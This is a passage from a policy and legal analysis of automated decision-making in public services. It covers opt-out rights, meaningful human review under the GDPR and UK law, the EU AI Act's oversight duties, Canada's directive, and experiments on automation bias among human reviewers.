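The United States came closer to a general opt-out for public services, then abandoned it. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of five principles. The White House's *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* sets out the last principle, that people should be able to opt out of automated systems "in favor of a human alternative, where appropriate". What is appropriate depends on people's reasonable expectations in the situation, with a focus on broad access and protection from especially harmful effects.

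In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to offer a convenient opt-out from "rights-impacting" AI by 1 December 2024. The requirement appeared in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. Broadly, it covered AI whose output served as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. The opt-out had to be "prominent, readily available, and accessible", and agencies had to ensure that using it did not impose discriminatory burdens. The World Privacy Forum (2024) considered the provision notable because the memorandum also classed the government's use of biometrics, such as face recognition, as affecting rights.

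The duty had large gaps. It applied only "where practicable", and agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely against fraud or cybersecurity incidents or in criminal investigations. The Blueprint describes a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people, who then had wages withheld and tax refunds seized. The 2024 opt-out would not have covered such a system if an agency used it only to detect fraud. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the duty by showing that a human alternative would be less fair or that an opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship.

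On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). M-25-21 lists seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals, but not an opt-out. The law firm Covington notes that the new text omits both opt-outs and notices to negatively affected individuals (*OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements*, 2025). Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, also finds no opt-out provisions and describes a move towards remedies after the event.

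| | Blueprint, 2022 | M-24-10, 2024 | M-25-21, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out to a human | Recommended where appropriate | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only for pilots, when possible |
| Notice of an adverse AI decision | Recommended | Required | No general requirement |
| Human review or appeal | Recommended | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Force in 2026 | Never binding | Rescinded | Binding on agencies |

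All that remains of the opt-out is a condition for pilot programmes. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if, among other conditions, people who may interact with the AI can join or leave "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. A claimant may therefore be able to refuse a system during its pilot but lose that choice once it goes into full use. The rationale is that the full set of safeguards applies by then, but none of them lets her avoid the system.

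It is hard to say what people lost in practice, because federal agencies had to comply with the opt-out duty for only four months and have a poor record of carrying out AI requirements. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules.

In 2026, members of the public mainly have the prospect of human review and a chance to appeal, and even these are uneven. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the State Department's inventory contained no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.

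How an AI system is classified can matter more than how a safeguard is worded. Under M-25-21, AI used in pre-employment screening is presumed to be high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, as Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. If so, applicants for federal jobs could not opt out or appeal under the memorandum, although other laws might still help them.

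Agencies can also avoid requirements through waivers. When OMB consulted on the 2024 memorandum, some commenters warned that chief AI officers would have too much discretion. OMB responded by requiring annual certification and a public summary of each waiver, as it explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). The 2025 memorandum keeps both requirements. A new Department of Homeland Security policy goes further by allowing the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its directive, even those on prohibited uses, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

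A claimant could not enforce the memorandum herself, because OMB states that the memorandum governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. She would need another legal basis, such as disability law, which the Blueprint mentions as a possible ground for requiring a human alternative.

### When an opt-out exists only on paper

Suppose an agency takes two days to decide a claim automatically and six weeks if staff handle it. It tells every claimant about both routes and lets them choose. A claimant with savings can wait for an official, but one whose rent is due on Friday cannot, so the second claimant has a right to opt out only in name. Some delay is unavoidable because people work more slowly than computers, but the agency could still give both claimants a real choice by paying a provisional amount while an official reviews the claim.

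The White House text gives useful tests for an opt-out. The instructions should be brief, clear and easy to find, and agencies should check this through research with actual users. Neither the request nor the human process that follows should be unreasonably slow or burdensome, and nobody should be worse off for opting out. An opt-out fails these tests if the link is at the bottom of a privacy policy, or if the form sends people to an office that has closed.

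The harshest penalty for refusing is losing the benefit. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone, and had no human alternative readily available. According to the White House, this denied many people access to benefits. Some of them just had no smartphone, but to the agency they look the same as people who object to automation, because neither group completes the process.

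Such people are common in Europe too. In 2023, only about 56 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had at least basic digital skills, according to Eurostat. An online-only opt-out is useless to many of the people who need it most. To address this problem, the Blueprint recommends that agencies test the human alternative with people who had trouble with the automated system.

Suspicion of people who refuse the digital route is harder to detect than delay. If a fraud model treats a paper application or a missing phone number as a warning sign, these people will face more checks without knowing why. The agency could find this out by comparing how often it investigates similar claimants who used different routes, but an outsider could not. Under the fraud exception in the 2024 memorandum, claimants had no right to keep their cases out of such a model.

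A claimant who refuses automated handling may still be affected by the software, because the official who takes over the file may see its score at the top of the screen. M-24-10 described an opt-out "from the AI functionality", so an agency following it would have had to keep the score out of the human process. The Blueprint adds that when a person overrules an automated decision, the agency must enter the new decision throughout its systems and undo the consequences of the old one. Otherwise, the next automated run may stop a payment that the official had restored.

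The Blueprint called for regularly published data on who chooses the human alternative and how long it takes. No federal rule now requires this data. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state whether deployed high-impact AI has an established appeal process, but it has no field about opt-outs or their use.

Even accurate opt-out rates are hard to interpret. If 1 percent of claimants opt out, the other 99 percent may be satisfied, unaware of the choice or afraid that opting out will delay their claims. An agency could learn more by moving the option to the top of the page for a random half of claimants. If 8 percent of that half then opt out, the original rate was low more because of where the link was placed than because claimants were satisfied with the software.

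### Chatbots as the first contact

A chatbot that answers questions about a benefit makes no formal decision, but it can determine whether a person applies. If it wrongly tells a student that students never qualify, she may not apply. The agency then has no claim to refuse, so she receives no decision letter and has nothing to appeal. Opt-outs and appeals that apply only to formal decisions therefore cannot protect her.

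In 2024 the news site The Markup tested the chatbot on New York City's official website for businesses and found that it told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city. A tenant turned away because of that advice could not have opted out of the chatbot, because the landlord would have been the one using it.

Public bodies already run many tools of this general type. Radu counts 176 published AI tools in the CEPEJ's database of judicial systems, of which 36 provide information or assistance and 91 are for court users, among other audiences. These counts include more than chatbots, and they do not measure how often people get a wrong answer or fail to reach a member of staff.

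The American rules leave much of this area unsettled. Under M-25-21, AI that serves as a principal basis for a person's "ability to apply for" critical federal services is presumed to be high-impact. This presumption plausibly covers a chatbot that takes applications and can end them. It probably doesn't cover one that only explains the service's rules, even if the explanation leads an eligible person to give up.

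In 2022 the White House described customer service chatbots as a success where they pass people on to human staff, and mentioned call centres where callers can dial zero for an operator. The equivalent for a public service would be a phone number visible from the first screen and staff who can see the conversation so far. The agency should also record the date of first contact as the date of the claim. Otherwise, a claimant who spends two weeks trying to get past a chatbot could lose two weeks of benefit.

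### Are opt-outs worth the cost?

Running two procedures costs more than running one, and the difference depends mainly on how many people opt out. Suppose an agency handles a million claims a year and its officials need 20 minutes for each claim that leaves the automated route. If 2 percent of claimants opt out, the officials need about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time staff. At 30 percent, they need 100,000 hours and more than sixty staff. Offices, training and a second set of procedures add fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small agency's budget than a large one's.

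Opponents of funding a human route can argue that the money would help more people if the agency spent it on fixing the software. This is a good argument against running a full duplicate service for a simple, reliable calculation. It is weaker where many people choose the human route, because a third of claimants opting out of an automated system suggests that something is wrong with it. A human route also keeps staff who know how to decide claims, and the agency will need them when the system fails.

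People who opt out can choose to accept slower service, provided the agency has told them about it. The effect on everyone else is more troubling, because complex cases wait longer if officials spend their time on simple ones whose claimants merely prefer a person. The German approach largely avoids this because it directs officials to tax returns where the taxpayer has something to add.

A harder objection concerns equal treatment. Two claimants with identical facts might get different results because only one chose an official. Officials have biases too, and confident, well-informed people may be the ones who find the better route. In 2024, OMB recognized this concern by making a less fair human alternative a ground for waiving the opt-out, but the chief AI officer had to demonstrate the unfairness, which requires comparing actual outcomes. Both routes must also apply the same legal conditions,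 so a persistent difference between their results means that at least one is applying the law incorrectly, an error that an agency with only one route would be less likely to notice.

Removing the human route also does not produce equal treatment when some people cannot use the digital one. For benefits with fixed legal conditions, the best case is for keeping telephone and paper channels open and requiring that a claim go to an official when the claimant reports something the software cannot assess. This would help more people than an opt-out link and cost less than a full duplicate service. A true opt-out remains important where people object to the processing itself, such as a face scan at a benefits office, because neither a correct result nor a later appeal would resolve that objection.

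## When does the law accept that a human made the decision?

Most people who deal with a benefits agency or a tax office cannot refuse its software, so their rights often depend on what an official did with the software's output. In the EU and the United Kingdom, the main safeguards against automated decisions apply only where software decided alone. The theory is that when an official takes a real part, the official's judgement protects the person instead. An agency can therefore avoid duties by having someone handle the output before the decision is sent, and courts and regulators then have to work out whether that person decided anything.

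### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which limited courts' use of automated processing in decisions that assess a person's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive broadened the rule, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the directive's version in May 2018.

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is "based solely on automated processing", and if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The last condition is rarely hard to apply in benefits or tax cases, because refusing a benefit or setting a tax bill changes somebody's legal position. It is harder to apply to software that only sorts files. If a program moves a housing claim down the queue, a delay of one day has only a slight effect, but after two months the claimant could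 lose the flat, and a court might well find that effect significant enough.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review". They rejected a literal reading, under which an agency could avoid the article by having a clerk press "send". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they are the usual starting point.

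A decision that meets all the conditions is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Public bodies mostly need the second exception. The German rule on automated tax assessments is an example, and its safeguards include the free-text field. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data such as health records, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. An agency that automates decisions on disability benefits will usually face this stricter test, because almost every claim contains medical information.

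Article 22 is worded as a right, but the authorities read it as a prohibition, so an agency without a valid exception breaks the law with its first automated refusal, even if no claimant objects. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the agency could continue until someone objected.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

It is hard to tell who made a decision when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

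The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without individuals having to invoke it.

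The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information.

The same reasoning could apply between public bodies. Suppose a tax authority calculates a fraud score for each household, and a benefits agency stops payments to almost every household that scores above a certain threshold. The tax authority might then be making automated decisions, even if it never writes to claimants. The ruling applies less clearly when one agency both calculates the score and acts on it, because that agency already has the information it needs to explain the result. In that case, a claimant would do better to argue that the caseworker's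 involvement was not meaningful.

The Court set no percentage at which a lender or an agency "draws strongly" on a score. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems, because officials who examine every file carefully will also agree with an accurate score nearly every time. A claimant who wants to show that the score decided her case needs evidence of how officials reach their decisions, such as how long they spend on a file and which documents they open.

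### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far involves drivers for a private company. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined two Uber companies €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL worked on the case because a French human rights association had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's main European office is in the Netherlands.

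Uber temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed these blocks as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The blocks affected drivers significantly, since a driver with a blocked account can't earn through the platform.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said its policies include human reviews. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the company no longer closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, and it said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch authority has published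 no total for the automated suspensions.

The authority found no human involvement at all, so its decision does not show how much would have been enough. An April 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is more useful. Drivers had sued Uber for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had examined the cases. The court found the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove what its reviewers did and that they were able to do it.

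The Dutch authority takes a similar position in draft guidance it released for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. A caseworker with full power to change a result could therefore still fail the test by never using that power on files that are plainly wrong.

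### The British version since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but has now rewritten this part of it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

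Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament wrote this test into the statute, whereas EU law leaves it to guidelines and case law. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, treats profiling as strictly a stage before decision-making. Article 22A links the two stages, because the more a profile determines the outcome, the harder it is to say the official contributed anything.

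An agency may now make a significant decision by software alone without meeting one of the three EU exceptions, although it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A British council could therefore automate a parking permit more easily than a disability benefit.

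In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision based on personal data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties now cover decisions taken under a statute as well as those based on a contract or consent. In that respect, a British claimant has a clearer list of rights than Article 22 gives an EU claimant who was refused under a statute.

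The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a decision would not count if an officer could have stepped in but never did. Police forces must meet the ordinary test of meaningful involvement, but they can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with a person meaningfully involved.

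Under Article 22D, a minister can also make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do, or do not, involve a human meaningfully, if both Houses of Parliament approve. A government could use this power to stop agencies from counting a quick glance as meaningful involvement, or to allow it.

The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making*, the draft requires the human reviewer to contribute actively and rules out a "token gesture". The reviewer must look at the decision before the organisation applies it to the person, so an agency cannot count its appeals team as human involvement in the original refusal. The reviewer must also be able to alter the decision and have enough training. The ICO plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

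Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights agrees that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This matters because an agency can satisfy the committee's wording with well-trained, independent staff but leave them too little time to act on their views, for example by giving each of them 400 files a day. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser at the ministry responsible for the government's transparency standard, but wrote in a personal capacity.

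### When the official's involvement is real

Once a human's involvement counts as meaningful, none of the four British safeguards apply, however much the software influenced the official. Suppose a caseworker spends fifteen minutes on a claim, reads the file, and refuses it mainly because a model rated the applicant's account of her household as unreliable. Because the caseworker made the decision, Article 22C gives the applicant no safeguards, even though the caseworker had no way to check the rating.

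*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) places the risk of over-reliance mainly in this kind of partial automation, where an official works alongside an automated process. The law's specific safeguards therefore don't apply in the setting where an official's trust in the machine matters most. Experiments and audits are needed to show whether reviewers actually catch the machine's mistakes.

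Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes to fill the gap with an older rule of English public law. In the 1970s *Tameside* case, a newly elected council wanted to drop an approved plan to abolish its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time, especially as teachers threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the plan. He lost in the House of Lords, where Lord Diplock reasoned that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

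Huq argues that an authority that relies on AI must also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. In the household example, the agency would need to know not only that the model gave a low rating, but also whether it was designed for claims like this one and how often its ratings are wrong. How much the agency must investigate would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. A program that puts files in date order would need much less investigation than one whose rating usually settles the claim.

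The legal duty belongs to the authority, so individual caseworkers don't have to audit the statistical model themselves. The authority can test the system once, before putting it into use, and give its staff the results. In *AI in local decision-making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson also applies *Tameside* to councils and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where key inputs came from or how good they are.

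The more serious difficulty is that courts rarely intervene. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court explained that the authority itself chooses what to investigate and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational.

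An agency that had read a supplier's accuracy report and run a modest trial would probably pass the rationality test, even if an independent audit would have been much better. An agency would be more likely to fail if it never asked for an error rate, or if it kept using a model after learning that it misjudged shared households. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that the existing standard is enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the standard can stay, because when an agency relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability is central to a rational decision. That is a sound reading of the test, but claimants would still have to prove something close to irrationality in an agency's use of software they have not seen.

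As Huq notes, courts have also held that relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. The duty therefore helps claimants more in immigration or social care, where officials weigh many circumstances, than with a benefit set by a fixed formula. In formula cases, a claimant can usually win more simply by showing that the result is wrong.

English law offers a stronger challenge when the suspected fault is discrimination. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the *Tameside* duty together with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to equality. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live face recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty because the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial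 or sex bias. The claimant had to prove only that the police had not checked properly, not that the software was biased. This ruling is the closest English courts have come to the duty Huq proposes, though it covers only one kind of defect.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not set a test for who made a particular decision. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

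Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require an official to approve each result. An agency could issue thousands of refusals a night without a signature and still comply, provided that trained staff monitored the system and could stop it. The article requires confirmation of individual results only for certain remote biometric identification systems, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A claimant who wants to know whether a human decided her case must still look to Article 22 of the GDPR. But Article 14 applies to decision support as well as full automation, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign each decision.

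The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The legislature dealt with the AI part first, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, with some other high-risk systems following in 2028.

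The part of the package that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a permission, listing when organisations may decide by software alone. It also wanted to allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even where a human could have made them. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected to replacing a prohibition that has limited exceptions. The rewording would have mattered more to banks and platforms than to benefits agencies, which rely on statutes, but it would have weakened the argument that Article 22 forbids automated decisions by default.

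The member states seem reluctant to make the change. An early draft of their common position appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They settled that position on 21 October 2026. White reports changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies but none to Article 22, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament is likely to adopt its own position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations can only start after that. Article 22 applies as it stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

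### Canada: more human involvement where more is at stake

Canada's federal government first considers the harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers technology that either assists or replaces officials' judgement, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official sign the decision.

Before using a system, the department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system on one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with minor effects that are easy to reverse, and level IV is for decisions with very serious, irreversible effects. At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a human must make the final decision.

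The department answers the questions itself, and its answers about safeguards can change the level. Suppose a system's impact score is 58 percent, above the 50 percent line between levels II and III. If the department reports at least 80 percent of the possible mitigation measures, such as consultation and data checks, the method deducts 15 percent from the impact score. The system then falls to level II, where a human doesn't have to make the decision. The deduction rewards careful preparation, but a claimant can lose a human decision-maker because of measures she may never hear about.

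The European approach applies the same test of human involvement to every decision with a significant effect, whether it concerns a small travel refund or a family's only income. Canada's approach avoids this oddity, but at the upper levels its requirement that a human make the final decision sets no standard for how closely that person must look. Departments must, however, train staff to review and oversee their systems.

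### One refusal, three procedures

In the invented housing allowance case, the agency refused a single mother because its program counted back pay that the law excludes. Suppose the agency could have made this decision in three ways.

In the first case, the program sends the letter overnight. In the second, the program prepares a list of 400 refusals and an official approves them all within an hour, which leaves nine seconds for each. In the third, a caseworker reads the application, recalculates the income, notices an unusually high wage for May and asks for a payslip. The request goes to an old address, no reply comes, and he refuses the claim.

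| Rule | Sent automatically | Signed after nine seconds | Decided after a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies; the agency needs a law that authorises automation and provides safeguards | Very probably applies, because the review is a token | Does not apply |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, representations, human intervention, contestation | Very probably the same | Does not apply |
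| *Tameside* duty | Reasonable inquiries before the agency adopts the program | The same, with heavy reliance on the program | Reasonable inquiries into the facts and any output the caseworker relied on |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Applies only if the program is a high-risk AI system | The same | The same |
| Canada's directive | Allowed at levels I and II | Allowed at levels I and II; doubtful above | Allowed at all levels |

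The AI Act would probably not apply to this program, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and applies to simple income calculations as well as neural networks. If the agency instead assessed eligibility with a model trained on past claims, Article 14 of the AI Act would apply to all three procedures.

No law sets a minimum number of seconds for human review. Nine seconds may be enough to see that an applicant has left a form unsigned, but not to open an application and a wage report and compare three months of income. The case for treating a refusal based on that comparison as automated is even stronger if the approval screen does not show the wage report or has no button for changing the result.

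After the automatic refusal, the claimant has a right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In Britain, she could also send in the payslip and insist that a person look at it. If the refusal follows a full review, she has none of these special rights, even though the refusal is just as wrong. She can still use the ordinary review and appeal process and ask the agency to correct its data.

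In practice, the second procedure may leave her worst off. Legally, she has the same rights as after an automatic refusal, but the agency regards the decision as human, so its letter is unlikely to mention those rights. She can't tell from the signature that the official spent only nine seconds on the decision. The agency's system log would show this, and a regulator could demand the log because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate their compliance. But someone would first have to suspect that the official had not read her file.

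## Do human reviewers correct the system's mistakes?

An official who spends fifteen minutes on every file will usually pass the legal test of meaningful involvement, even if she misses most of the system's mistakes.

A good reviewer keeps correct outputs and changes wrong ones. Automation bias makes reviewers accept too much. They may act on a wrong output, or do nothing because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject correct outputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points out that both lead to worse decisions. An agency that only warns its staff not to trust the computer may therefore replace one problem with the other.

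*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites Langer, Baum and Schlicker, who analyse oversight using signal detection theory. The theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones as separate from her readiness to intervene. A warning mainly makes her readier to intervene. She needs more information, skill or time to get better at telling the outputs apart.

### Why the override rate proves little

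Suppose four officials each review 1,000 benefit decisions. Every decision is either right or wrong, and overriding a wrong one puts it right.

| Official | Wrong before review | Overrides | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

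Officials A and B both override 1 percent of decisions. A has an accurate system and catches nearly all its mistakes, while B corrects only the most obvious tenth of its system's mistakes. C and D both override 10 percent, but D chooses which decisions to override no better than chance and leaves more claimants with a wrong result than no review would. A low override rate therefore does not prove that an official defers to the system or that the system is accurate, and a high rate does not prove that review works.

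The agency can't tell these officials apart unless it knows which outputs were wrong. If a benefit has fixed legal conditions, an expert can re-examine the file to find out. In other fields, people disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring software, where it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept the software provider's interpretation of fairness. Undue influence by the software is hard to show when there is no agreed correct outcome, and the paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now.

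### Automation bias and selective adherence

Officials may also follow a system's advice only when it fits what they already believe about a group of people. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. They tested for it, and for automation bias, in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether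 it came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their evidence for selective adherence therefore doesn't come from officials, and we don't know how long any effect of the scandal would last.

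The comparison with a human expert also limits the finding on automation bias. Participants did not trust a machine more than a person, but they may have trusted both too much.

Selective adherence would be hard to spot in an agency's statistics. An official who checks refusals carefully for one group and approves them quickly for another can have an ordinary override rate. To detect this, the agency would have to compare how many wrong outputs the official corrects for each group.

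### An experiment with discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" models did not.

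In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

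The professionals were equally likely to follow either kind of model, and followed neither very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Those who worked alone favoured women. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the bias over nationality remained. With the generic model, they disadvantaged women and Italians. A low rate of compliance therefore does not protect against discrimination. If advice changes only a few choices in every hundred but always pushes them in the same direction, a reviewer is unlikely to notice the pattern in her own 12 decisions.

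Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals followed the generic model more when it matched their own preferences. But in their measurements, these preferences affected choices about equally whether the professionals used a fair model, a generic model or no model. The professionals kept their biases when they used AI, and there is little sign that AI strengthened those biases.

In its summary of the experiment, the European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim, which the researcher Ben Green also makes in his critique of oversight policies. They do not show that oversight perpetuates discrimination, because the experiment did not compare the professionals with a generic model that decided alone. The professionals followed the model so loosely that they probably weakened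 its bias.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Researchers know the right answer in an experiment, but a real court decision can prevent them from seeing part of the outcome. Kosuke Imai and colleagues faced this problem in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), where they report what they believe is the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

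The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at an arrested person's first hearing whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in randomly selected cases. This tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

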